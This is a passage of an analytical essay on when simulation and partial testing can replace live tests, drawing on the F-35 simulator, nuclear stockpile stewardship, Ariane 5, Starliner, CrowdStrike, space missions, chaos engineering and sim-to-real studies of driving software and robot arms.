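The F-35 programme started work on the Joint Simulation Environment in 2015, after abandoning a simulator that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, was developing. It expected to reach full production at the end of 2019. Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023) attributes the delay to technical problems and the pandemic.

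Validation took much of the time. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of its annual report for fiscal 2022, describes how engineers had to validate each component model, then check that the models interacted correctly. Each round could reveal new faults, and correcting them meant repeating some of the analysis. According to AFOTEC, the Air Force's test centre, the work sped up only in late 2022, when the operational testers joined the validation team and took over the simulator's management.

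Pilots flew the last simulated mission on 21 September 2023. By then, Lockheed Martin had built more than 900 F-35s, 628 of them for the US services. The results could still affect tactics, repairs and later software, but they came too late to inform decisions to buy those aircraft. Formal approval for full production would not change the rate much, because production had already reached its ceiling. The simulator replaced a live test that was impossible to run, but it supplied no operational test results for most of the years when those aircraft were being built.

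Officials certified the F-35 simulator with 65 known deficiencies, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2023. These were shortfalls against the simulator's own requirements, not faults in the aircraft, and they concerned how it modelled the F-35, the battlefield and other friendly and enemy systems. The simulator's team had ranked its problems by whether they would affect the trials, and by October 2022 only two of those it had to fix first remained. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds for the 65 deficiencies and judged the testing adequate.

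Certifying an imperfect simulator can be reasonable, but outsiders cannot judge whether this one was good enough. The public documents do not list the 65 deficiencies or show which way each might skew the results, and the released version of the final report omits most of the mission results. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, and General Mark Kelly, who led its combat command, expressed confidence, but they were also responsible for the aircraft. DOT&E stated that the results do not support conclusions about more advanced enemies or harder conditions than those in the trials.

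### The simulator and the aircraft after 2023

The Pentagon approved full production in March 2024. The aircraft has kept changing, and the simulator has not kept up.

After the main development phase ended in 2018, the programme planned to issue new software every six months and to depend more on simulation and less on flight tests. DOT&E found that the programme made no significant additions to its simulators. Without enough simulation to replace some of the flight tests, test crews flew new software, reported its faults, waited for corrections and flew again.

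*F-35 Lightning II*, in DOT&E's latest annual report, covers the year to September 2025. It describes a software version that was due in March 2023 but had still not reached ordinary squadrons after at least 13 attempts. During the year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

The simulator used in 2023 represented still older software. The programme planned to have the simulator accredited for the delayed version in early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The US services had received 812 F-35s by September 2025. DOT&E also called it unacceptable that the programme had only one update of the aircraft model under contract beyond the next year's release.

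### Nuclear weapons without nuclear explosions

The United States set off its last nuclear test explosion on 23 September 1992. Congress then imposed a moratorium, and later presidents kept it. Since then, the weapons laboratories have certified the country's warheads through a programme called stockpile stewardship.

The programme replaces only part of the live testing. The armed forces still fly missiles and drop bombs with dummy warheads, and engineers can test fuzes, batteries and detonators as often as they like, but they cannot test the nuclear explosion. In a modern warhead, ordinary explosives crush a hollow shell of plutonium, called a pit. This causes the first nuclear explosion, known as the primary, which has to be strong enough to set off a second, larger stage.

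The laboratories start from the records of 1,054 American tests, including some that failed. They write computer models of the physics and check whether the models reproduce the old measurements. Each year they take some warheads apart to look for corrosion, cracks and other signs of age. They also run experiments that reproduce parts of a detonation. At Los Alamos, scientists crush mock pits made of other heavy metals and photograph them with X-rays. Beneath the Nevada desert, they use explosives on real plutonium in subcritical experiments, designed so that no self-sustaining chain reaction can begin. A giant laser at Livermore creates small fusion reactions under extreme heat and pressure.

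To turn all this into a decision, they compare margins with uncertainties. The margin M is the difference between what a part of the weapon should deliver and the least that would work. U is the uncertainty in that difference. Suppose a primary should release 10 units of energy, the second stage needs at least 7, and the uncertainty is 1.5:

M / U = (10 − 7) / 1.5 = 2

If ageing reduced the expected output to 9, the ratio would fall to 1.33. If engineers instead replaced a part with one never tested in an explosion, the output might stay at 10, but the uncertainty could double to 3, and the ratio would be 1. The laboratories want the ratio comfortably above 1. When it gets too low, they can reduce the uncertainty with experiments or raise the margin, for example by replacing the primary's boost gas more often. The directors of the three laboratories report each year on whether the country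 needs an explosive test, and so far they have not asked for one.

### The dispute over resuming tests

Supporters cite outside reviews. JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, concluded in 2006 that the plutonium in most types of primary would last at least 100 years. In 2009 it found that the laboratories could extend the warheads' lives for decades with methods like those already in use. A National Research Council committee reached a similar conclusion in 2012, provided that the government kept paying for the laboratories and their staff.

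Explosive tests were never a statistical check on reliability, since five successful explosions of one type of warhead would show with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than 45 percent of the time. Even in the testing era, confidence depended on understanding the physics and on testing the other parts in large numbers. One new explosion would mainly show whether the models had predicted its measurements correctly.

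Critics worry that many small changes could add up to a warhead that differs substantially from the design that worked. M and U don't account for failure modes that nobody has thought of, so their ratio can look healthy even when such a failure is possible. The models and the experts' estimates of the models' errors may also rest on the same mistaken physics. Most of the designers who saw their predictions fail in a real test have retired. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the United States should test new warheads in the real world and not only with computer models.

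The history of testing gives the critics some support. In 1987 three scientists at Livermore told Congress that a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after entering service to resolve problems. Their colleague Ray Kidder examined the same history but concluded that many of the troubled designs had entered service around the testing pause of 1958 to 1961 without adequate tests. His explanation reduces the concern about old designs that were thoroughly tested but increases it for new ones.

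JASON made that distinction too. In 2007 the group reported that certification of the government's proposed "reliable replacement warhead" without testing was not yet assured, and Congress soon stopped funding the warhead. The same question now applies to two planned warheads, the W87-1 and the W93. The government says it can certify both without explosions because they draw on designs from the testing era, but they will need newly made parts. In 2019 JASON also called for more work on how plutonium ages and for the country to resume making pits as soon as possible.

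At the end of October 2025, Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, whose department is responsible for warhead testing, said that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. If so, the laboratories would continue the kind of testing they were already doing. But "on an equal basis" could also include very small nuclear explosions, because US officials have accused Russia and China of secretly setting them off. Official plans allow two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented underground test, so one ordered that October would take place in late 2027 at the earliest. A simpler explosion, intended mainly as a political signal, could take place within a year, but the laboratories would learn much less from it.

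### The live record behind each weapon

| Weapon | Live record of the complete weapon | Main stand-in | Changes the live record did not cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark 14 | No peacetime shots at ships with a live warhead | Exercise heads and a depth recorder | Higher speed, heavier warhead, moved sensor |
| F-35 | 89 missions with simulated missiles, 75 live weapon events | 64 simulated missions | Repeated new software, new computers |
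| Nuclear warheads | 1,054 explosions of many designs | Physics models and partial experiments | Ageing and replacement parts |

The case for replacing live tests is strongest when there is a large record of them and the design changes little. A long record alone is not enough. The Navy had decades of experience with torpedoes and based its contact exploder on one that had worked, but the exploder failed because the new torpedo was about 50% faster. The F-35 has a recent and detailed record, but each software release makes some of it out of date. The nuclear laboratories have both a large test record and stable designs for the old warheads, but would lose some of that stability with a new design.

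This ranking is based on the quality of the evidence behind the models, because the results cannot be compared directly. Submarine captains suspected that the Mark 14 torpedo was faulty within weeks of going to war, but finding all its faults took far longer. The F-35 has fought, but its simulated missions assumed much denser defences than most it has met. Nobody has exploded a warhead certified under stockpile stewardship, so the absence of failures since 1992 is not evidence of success. Partial experiments provide better evidence, because the laboratories can predict the result before they run one and find out within days if they were wrong.

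The F-35 programme could do something similar by updating the simulated aircraft with every software release and checking the simulation against flights of the same version. DOT&E has recommended that the programme pay for a new simulation model of the aircraft with each release.

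## What accident investigations say about tests that were not run

Most of the F-35's simulated results are secret, so outsiders cannot check how well the simulator replaced live testing. After an accident, investigators can often check this for the system that failed. They read the test records, ask engineers why they skipped a test, and sometimes run it to see whether it would have revealed the fault.

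### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on its first flight and exploded at about 3,700 metres (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996). The European and French space agencies appointed an independent board of inquiry, which traced the failure to the guidance software.

Two identical guidance units measured Ariane 5's orientation and movement. Their design, including most of the software, came from the older Ariane 4. One routine aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff, so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the developers preferred not to change software that worked.

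The routine calculated a number related to horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any software error. The backup had done the same a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that did not exist.

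The programmers had known that such conversions could fail, and had identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left out the other three to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values could never get too large. That was true of this variable on Ariane 4, but the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the assumption against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

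The supplier tested the guidance unit rigorously against environmental stresses, some harsher than Ariane 5 would impose, but never ran it through the new rocket's countdown and flight path. Another contractor then simulated many complete flights with much of the real electronics connected, but used software models in place of the guidance units. The project had originally planned to connect the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals. It dropped the idea in 1992 because the units had already passed their own tests and the artificial signals would have been less precise than a model's output. Engineers also needed to practise failures, and they could not make real hardware fail on demand.

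The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project had drawn the wrong conclusion. A system test has to show that the parts work together, and a real unit with imprecise signals does that better than a precise model. The missing test could have been run on the ground, since engineers reproduced the failure after the accident by running the guidance software on a computer with the recorded trajectory. Live evidence had contributed to the mistake, because the software's successful flights had all been on Ariane 4, at that rocket's speeds.

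### Starliner's first flight

Boeing's Starliner capsule, built to carry NASA astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first orbital flight without a crew in December 2019. The capsule copied the time from its Atlas 5 rocket hours too early, before the rocket had set its clock for launch. After separation, the capsule's software calculated that the engine burn needed to reach a stable orbit had already happened, and skipped it. Controllers ordered the burn, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station.

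In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said the team had tested the mission in pieces because a single simulated run from launch to docking took more than 25 hours. Its joint simulation with the rocket's maker ended when the capsule separated. The fault was in the information passed between the rocket and the capsule, and it led the capsule to miss a burn due about half an hour after liftoff. Mulholland said that running the simulation for some minutes longer would have exposed the error.

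The capsule had a second fault, which could have destroyed it. Before re-entry, the crew module discards the service module, which carries most of the thrusters. The service module's controller needed one map of its thrusters for the joined spacecraft and another for flying alone, but it had only the first. Without the second map, the discarded module could have struck the crew module and damaged its heat shield. Boeing had tested this software with an emulator, a stand-in for the controller, because the real one was in New Mexico for thruster firings. The emulator also lacked the correct map, so the test could not reveal the error.

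By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory. After the clock failure, engineers looking for other mistakes ran the separation sequence in a simulation that now included the real controller. They found the fault and sent the capsule in orbit a correction that probably saved it.

The third problem was harder to anticipate on the ground. The capsule had trouble locking on to NASA's relay satellites 37 times, 36 of them over northern Europe and Russia. NASA traced the problem to radio interference. A laboratory test would have included that interference only if somebody had known to measure and reproduce it.

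The joint investigation made 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020). One was to run a full end-to-end test before every flight. Before the next mission, Boeing and NASA ran a five-day simulation, mostly in Boeing's Houston laboratory, according to SciTechDaily. Boeing also repeated the uncrewed flight, and the capsule reached the station in 2022.

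### Starliner's thrusters

During that second flight, three of the service module's thrusters failed. In June 2024, on the first flight with astronauts, five shut down as the capsule approached the station, and it briefly could not fully control its movement. Controllers recovered four, and the capsule docked. NASA later brought it home empty, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. NASA now classes the crewed flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

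SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) gives the investigators' most probable causes of the thruster failures: some oxidiser vaporised on its way to the thrusters, and Teflon seals in the valves bulged out of place and restricted the flow. Heat made both problems worse. New Space Economy, a secondary summary of the findings, adds that earlier ground tests fired the thrusters in isolation, away from the larger engines that heat them in flight, and that testers cooled the thrusters between runs to save time. If that account is right, the tests left out the heat that would have exposed the weakness.

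A better ground test could reproduce the fault. While the Starliner capsule was still docked, engineers fired a thruster on the ground in patterns like those of the mission, then tried longer and more frequent pulses. The thruster lost power as the ones in space had, according to Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024).

NASA also had earlier warnings. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' finding that tests before the 2019 flight had shown the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving it. Thrusters had also failed in live testing, on both uncrewed flights, but NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in a briefing reported by Aerospace America that the inquiries into earlier problems often stopped short of the cause and sometimes got it wrong.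 Poor data hampered the inquiries. New Space Economy reports that thruster pulses could be as short as five milliseconds, too brief for the capsule's pressure readings to capture reliably, and that engineers blamed faulty sensors.

The Starliner case also parallels Ariane. Universe Today's *Report Blames NASA and Boeing for Botched Starliner Flight Test* reports that the investigators criticised engineers for relying too much on designs already approved for other uses.

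Boeing has since added thermal barriers and parts that carry heat away, and changed the software to fire the thrusters less often. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reports that thruster temperatures fell by about 100°F in ground tests. NASA still wants a live test of the changes. *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* (CBS News, 2026) describes an uncrewed flight for that purpose, now planned for January 2027. Astronauts are due to fly in 2028, after Boeing also redesigns the valve part that holds the seals.

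### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that these were less than 1 percent of all Windows devices, but they included machines at airlines and hospitals.

CrowdStrike's software looked for patterns of suspicious behaviour listed in a file. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of pattern had 21 fields, but the program that used the patterns supplied only 20 values. In the tests and the first four releases, the twenty-first field accepted any value, so the program never had to read the missing value. A pattern released on 19 July required a particular value in that field. When the program tried to check it, it read past the end of its data. Because the program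 ran in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed.

An automated validator had passed the file because the validator was also written for 21 values. Similarly, Newport's depth recorder had missed the Mark 14 torpedo's depth error because the recorder had the same error.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains why nobody tried the new file on a real computer first. The company trusted the validator, a stress test from March and the four earlier releases, none of which had used the twenty-first field. It released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff and then to customers who volunteered, but it did not do this with pattern files, which it designed for responding quickly to new attacks.

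Loading CrowdStrike's faulty update file on a few ordinary computers would have taken only minutes, though speed matters in security because customers remain exposed while they wait for an update. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then machines had already crashed. The company now tests every new file in the program that reads it and also releases these files in stages.

### How live the missing tests had to be

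| Fault | A test that would probably have exposed it | Did it have to be live? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ariane 5's guidance software | Run the real software on the new flight path | No |
| Starliner's clock | Continue the joint simulation past the first burn | No |
| Starliner's thruster map | Simulate separation with the real controller | No |
| Starliner's radio link | Fly over the source of the interference | Probably |
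| Starliner's thrusters | Fire them on the ground with realistic heat and timing | No |
| CrowdStrike's file | Load it on one Windows computer | No, but it needed the real program |

The Ariane 501 inquiry supports the conclusion that engineers should not model a part when they could connect the real one, and that they should test reused parts under the new conditions. People often cite the failure as proof that simulation cannot replace flight, but the inquiry doesn't support so broad a claim, because the missing test for most of these faults was a better simulation.

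### How Curiosity and Webb did without a full test

NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012 by a method nobody had used before. A heat shield and a parachute slowed the spacecraft, and then a rocket-powered platform lowered the 899-kilogram rover to the ground on nylon cords. Engineers could not rehearse the whole sequence on Earth, where gravity is more than twice as strong and the air about a hundred times as dense.

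The engineers tested the landing system's parts instead. They opened the full-sized parachute in a giant wind tunnel and carried the landing radar over the desert on a helicopter and a fighter jet. They also put samples of the heat shield in jets of very hot gas. The material first chosen failed, so the project switched to another in 2007. Two NASA centres used separate simulation programs to check each other's predictions. They varied the winds, air density and other conditions over thousands of simulated landings to see whether the spacecraft still had fuel and height to spare. The designers also had evidence from real landings, because the shape of the heat shield and the type of parachute dated from the Viking missions that landed in 1976. Radio signals took about 14 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers could not intervene, but a second computer on board could take over from the first.

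Curiosity landed about 2.4 kilometres from its target. Pebbles thrown up by the rocket exhaust probably broke one of its wind sensors, which was unexpected but harmless. NASA found a more worrying problem in 2014 and 2015, when it tested two larger parachutes at supersonic speed high in Earth's atmosphere. Both tore under less force than such parachutes had withstood in slow tests near the ground. Curiosity's parachute had passed the same sort of slow test, but its success in 2012 had not proved that the test was good enough. NASA then launched copies of the next rover's parachute on rockets three times before relying on it at Mars in 2021.

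The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, had to unfold a sunshield the size of a tennis court and a mirror 6.5 metres across, much too far away for astronauts to repair. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, meaning items whose failure could end the mission. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing independently, the chance that all of them would work would be

0.999³⁴⁴ ≈ 0.71

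For a 95 percent chance of success, each item would need a failure rate of about 1 in 6,700. By the rule of three, showing that directly would take about 20,000 trials of every item without a failure, which was not feasible.

Engineers therefore relied on wide margins and on tests of large pieces. They unfolded the sunshield several times in a clean room, supporting its weight to offset gravity, and kept the mirrors and instruments in a giant cold vacuum chamber for about 100 days. No chamber could hold the telescope with its sunshield open, so they predicted the final temperatures with a computer model, which they checked against tests of smaller assemblies. The ground tests did find faults. In 2018, after exposing the spacecraft to noise like that of a launch, engineers found that screws and washers had come off the sunshield's cover.

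Webb's designers also made some errors correctable. Motors behind each of the 18 mirror segments let controllers align the mirror in space. Webb's predecessor, Hubble, reached orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because the same faulty instrument was used to guide the polishing and check the result. Two other instruments had shown the error, but the makers trusted them less.

During Webb's deployment, controllers could stop after almost any step. When switches failed to confirm that the sunshield's cover had rolled back, they inferred from temperature and motion readings that it had. They later paused to deal with warm motors before tightening the sunshield. These substitutes for a full test were expensive. Webb cost about $10 billion and launched more than a decade late.

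### Live tests in small doses

Most products come in many copies, so developers can let a few of them take the first risk. In a staged release, the chance of seeing at least one failure among the first n copies is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the chance that any one copy fails. CrowdStrike's file crashed nearly every computer that loaded it, so ten would have been plenty. Suppose instead that a fault crashes one computer in 10,000. A first stage of 1,000 computers has only a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while a stage of 30,000 has a 95 percent chance. Released to 8.5 million machines at once, the same fault would crash about 850 of them. Staging is therefore most reliable against the faults that would do the most widespread damage.

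A staged release works less well when harm takes time to appear, as with a battery that swells after a year, or when the first users are unusual. Developers also have to watch the right measurements, which OpenAI failed to do before it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025.

Engineers can also test a new system without putting anyone at risk from its decisions by running it beside the old one, giving it the same live inputs and recording its answers while the old system stays in control. Before Facebook opened its chat service in 2008, it had users' browsers send invisible queries and messages to the new servers, which showed whether the servers could handle the load. This kind of trial cannot show how people would respond to the new system, because nothing it does reaches them.

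Some companies also cause faults in running services on purpose. In 2011 Netflix described Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are present to respond. Larger exercises cut off a whole region of its cloud provider, Amazon. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri and colleagues, 2016) explains the method Netflix's engineers use. They first predict a measurable result, usually that the number of customers starting a video per second will stay normal, and then cause a fault to test the prediction. When a real failure hit one of Amazon's regions in September 2015, Netflix moved its customers to other regions and credited its earlier practice.

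Google has run company-wide disaster exercises since 2006. Its handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) also describes a smaller test involving Chubby, an internal service that many other programs use. Chubby failed so rarely that teams began to build products that could not work without it, and each failure then caused other services to fail. Google's engineers now switch Chubby off deliberately in any quarter when it has been more reliable than promised. These shutdowns expose the teams' shared assumption that Chubby will always be available, which a simulator written by the same teams would probably contain as well.

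### When one failure is too many

Staged live testing depends on failures being small, quick to notice and reversible. Netflix can stop an experiment within seconds, and a failure usually means that some customers have to press play again. A developer with a single Mars rover can't try a change on a small group first. Staging also gives little protection when the damage can spread beyond the first users, as with an escaped virus, or when the people at risk never agreed to take part. Software recalls by driverless-car companies have prompted this objection about consent.

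The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 happened during a live test of a safety feature. The staff wanted to know whether a turbine would spin long enough after its steam supply stopped to power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Earlier attempts to find out had failed. The planners treated the test as an electrical matter and did not fully analyse its effects on the reactor. Operators switched off safety systems and ran the reactor at low power, where its design made it unstable, and it exploded when they tried to shut it down. Studying the turbine separately would have been slower and less realistic, but far safer.

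For some systems, the live test is the greatest danger. Their developers can still test parts, connect real equipment to simulated surroundings and keep wide safety margins. If they still can't answer an important question without a dangerous live test, they may have to leave the system unbuilt.

### Perrow and the high-reliability researchers

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that failures can combine in ways nobody planned for or can see at the time. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next and people have little chance to intervene. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

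His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Closed valves elsewhere had blocked the backup water supply. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Each failure was minor on its own, and designers could have planned for any one of them.

The number of possible failure combinations supports Perrow's point about foresight. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failed parts and about 166 million groups of three. Most are harmless, but engineers cannot test them all to find the harmful ones. Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts, which create new interactions. His argument applies to live testing as much as to simulation, since a short live trial includes very few of the combinations.

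The best-known reply to Perrow's theory comes from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. Starting in the 1980s, they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which had very few serious accidents although the theory seemed to predict more. They found that people in these organisations trained constantly, checked one another's work and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank. The organisations also rewarded people for reporting mistakes. In one often-told case, a sailor reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck. The crew sent airborne planes to land elsewhere until the tool was found, and the next day the sailor's commanders publicly commended him.

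In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. The records contained many close calls, which officials had often played down. In November 1979, for example, rehearsal data simulating a large Soviet attack got into the country's live warning system and set off a dangerous false alarm.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, made a good case that Three Mile Island was less of a surprise than Perrow suggested. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there had made much the same mistake, but this information did not reach the people who needed it. Ariane, Starliner and CrowdStrike fit Hopkins's account better than Perrow's, because engineers already knew how to run the tests that would have exposed most of the faults.

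The high-reliability research gives little support for skipping live tests, because the organisations it describes operate their real equipment every day. Aircraft carrier crews, for example, train at sea for months before a deployment. The owners of a new system lack that experience, however careful they are.

### The projects that inquiries never examine

Accident inquiries study failures, so they cannot show how often simulation was enough. Suppose 500 projects each skip a full test and five of them fail. Investigators will report that all five skipped the test, but no inquiry will cover the 495 that skipped it without harm, so readers may conclude that skipping tests is reckless. Judging whether skipping the test raised the risk would also require comparing the 1 percent failure rate with the rate among similar projects that ran it.

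Famous successes are also a selected group, and looking only at Curiosity and Webb makes their methods seem more reliable than they are. Europe's Schiaparelli lander, which shared those methods, reached Mars in 2016 after component tests and simulated landings. When its parachute opened, the lander swung more violently than its designers' models had predicted, and the sensor measuring its rotation stayed at its maximum reading for longer than expected. The software calculated that the lander was already below ground level, so it released the parachute and soon shut off the engines, about 3.7 kilometres up.

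Hindsight also makes a missing test look easier to choose than it was. The Ariane board noted that reviews in a programme of that size successfully handle thousands of problems and potential failures. After the explosion, the investigators knew which software to run and on which flight path, but the engineers would have had to pick that test beforehand from all the others they could have run.

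## Driving systems and robots tested both in simulation and in reality

An accident investigation can show that one simulation left something out, but to learn how often simulated and real results agree, researchers test the same system both ways. They have done this mostly with driving software and robot arms. Real trials of these systems are slow, but a failure on a small track or a laboratory table does little harm.

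### Why learned systems are harder to simulate

A conventional cruise control uses a few numbers, such as the car's speed and the distance to the car ahead, so an engineer knows what a simulator has to get right. A learned system, such as a neural network trained on recorded driving, takes in whole camera images and uses whatever patterns helped it choose the right action during training. Even a cheap robot arm with two cameras of 640 × 480 pixels gives its software about 1.8 million colour values at a time. Some of these values affect its decisions, but nobody has a list of which ones. A simulated street can look right to a person but lack a reflection or a sensor defect that changes what the network does. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that real and synthetic images can look alike but produce different responses inside a network.

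The system's own actions then make the difference grow. A car that steers one degree off course drifts about 35 centimetres sideways over 20 metres. Its camera records the lane from this new position, the network responds to that image, and the simulated and real drives diverge further. A car can therefore leave the road even if its network's output is nearly right for every recorded image.

### The six parts of a driving test

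The survey's six parts can each be real or modelled, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Part | Typical model | Example of what the model may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | A virtual road with chosen weather | Half-erased lane markings |
| Other road users | Scripted or learned behaviour | A cyclist who hesitates, then goes |
| Perception | Computed camera images and laser readings | Spray from a lorry |
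| Localisation | The exact position, supplied by the simulator | Poor satellite reception between tall buildings |
| Actuation | Equations for steering, tyres and brakes | A car that turns left more sharply than right |
| Control computer | The same software on an office machine | Commands that arrive late on the car's slower chip |

Research on these parts is uneven. Of the 235 studies, 109 dealt with the realism of scenarios and road users and 105 with perception, but only seven with localisation. About 76 percent tried to narrow the reality gap, and 15 of those had no real evaluation of whether their method worked.

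The survey sorts the main measurements into four families: sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies reported measurements from more than one family, and three reported all four. Just 34 studies measured safety outcomes. Results in one family may not predict results in another, since a better image may not change how the car drives, while a small delay can turn a near miss into a crash. Even studies that covered several families may not have checked whether one affects the next.

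Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to publish results for all four combinations of pass and fail in simulation and reality. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a simulator's mistakes are mostly false confidence (a pass in simulation but a failure in reality) or false alarms (the reverse). Developers can reduce false confidence by requiring a wider safety margin in simulation, but this produces more false alarms.

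### One small car in four settings

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, published such counts for a toy-sized car on indoor tracks. They tested two driving systems. One was a single neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, which they had trained on 50 real laps of their laboratory track. The other used separate modules to find obstacles with a depth sensor, plan a path around them and steer along it.

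They ran both systems in four settings. In software simulation, the car, the track and the sensor data were all virtual. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moved around the room, but its software received only simulated sensor data, which tracking cameras matched to the car's position. In mixed reality, the software received the car's real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. In the live test, the obstacles were real too.

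The easy course had obstacles on straight sections, and the hard one had an obstacle in a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room that was new to the network. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or off the track.

| System and course | Live | Software simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
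| Network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

The systems failed in a similar number of live runs (7 of 29) and software simulations (5 of 29), but no system failed on the same course in both. The five simulated failures were all false alarms on the network's hard course. The simulation missed all seven real failures, which happened on the modular system's hard course and in the new room.

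Mixed reality did best because most of the errors came from perception. On a standard scale of image similarity that runs up to 1, the simulated pictures of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, while the mixed-reality pictures scored 0.93. The network had learned from real images, so it made errors in simulation on a course it could drive in reality. In the new room, the real background caused errors that did not appear in simulation, because the simulator did not reproduce that background well enough.

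A further test confirmed the cause for the modular system. When the team bypassed its obstacle detection and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the system completed all eight hard runs both live and in simulation. The difference between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres.

The simulated car's movement also had large errors. Given the same commands as the real car, it went about 30 percent too far and its left turns were about 45 percent too tight. Using the real car nearly removed these errors, but the network still failed all five hard runs with simulated images. Replacing simulated parts with real ones did not help until the team replaced the images, which were causing the failures.

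The study is small. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 16 to 84 percent, so the exact match between mixed reality and the live test is partly luck. The simulator's graphics were not very realistic, and the team accepts that this may have exaggerated the gap. Mixed reality also needs a real car in a real room and runs no faster than real time, so it cannot provide millions of trials. When two of its virtual obstacles stood side by side 160 centimetres away, their outlines overlapped poorly with those of real obstacles in the same places.

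### Robot arms: the order and the success rate

Robotics researchers have more trials to compare because a robot arm can attempt a task in about a minute. They usually want to know which of several control programs, called policies, works best.

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a cheap robot arm and its table. Five control programs, none trained on real data from that set-up, moved household objects in 45 layouts, once in simulation and once in reality. Four were neural networks, and the fifth was an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to control the arm and used one of the four networks, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

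| Control program | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Overstatement, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The simulator ranked all five models in the right order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. It estimated the gaps between them much less accurately. Galaxea led GR00T by 11 points in simulation and by 29 in reality. π0.5 succeeded twice as often as MolmoAct2 in simulation, but in reality it led by one success in 45 trials, so repeating the real trials could easily have reversed their order.

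The simulation overstated the robot's success, in large part because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and the arm kept knocking it out of place. GR00T put a single object in the bin in nine of nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. Weighing the real bin would have allowed the testers to correct the simulation, but they would first have had to realise that its weight mattered.

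The individual trials are less reassuring than the ranking. Hickok's totals work out as follows:

| | Succeeded in reality | Failed in reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded in simulation | 69 | 57 |
| Failed in simulation | 10 | 89 |

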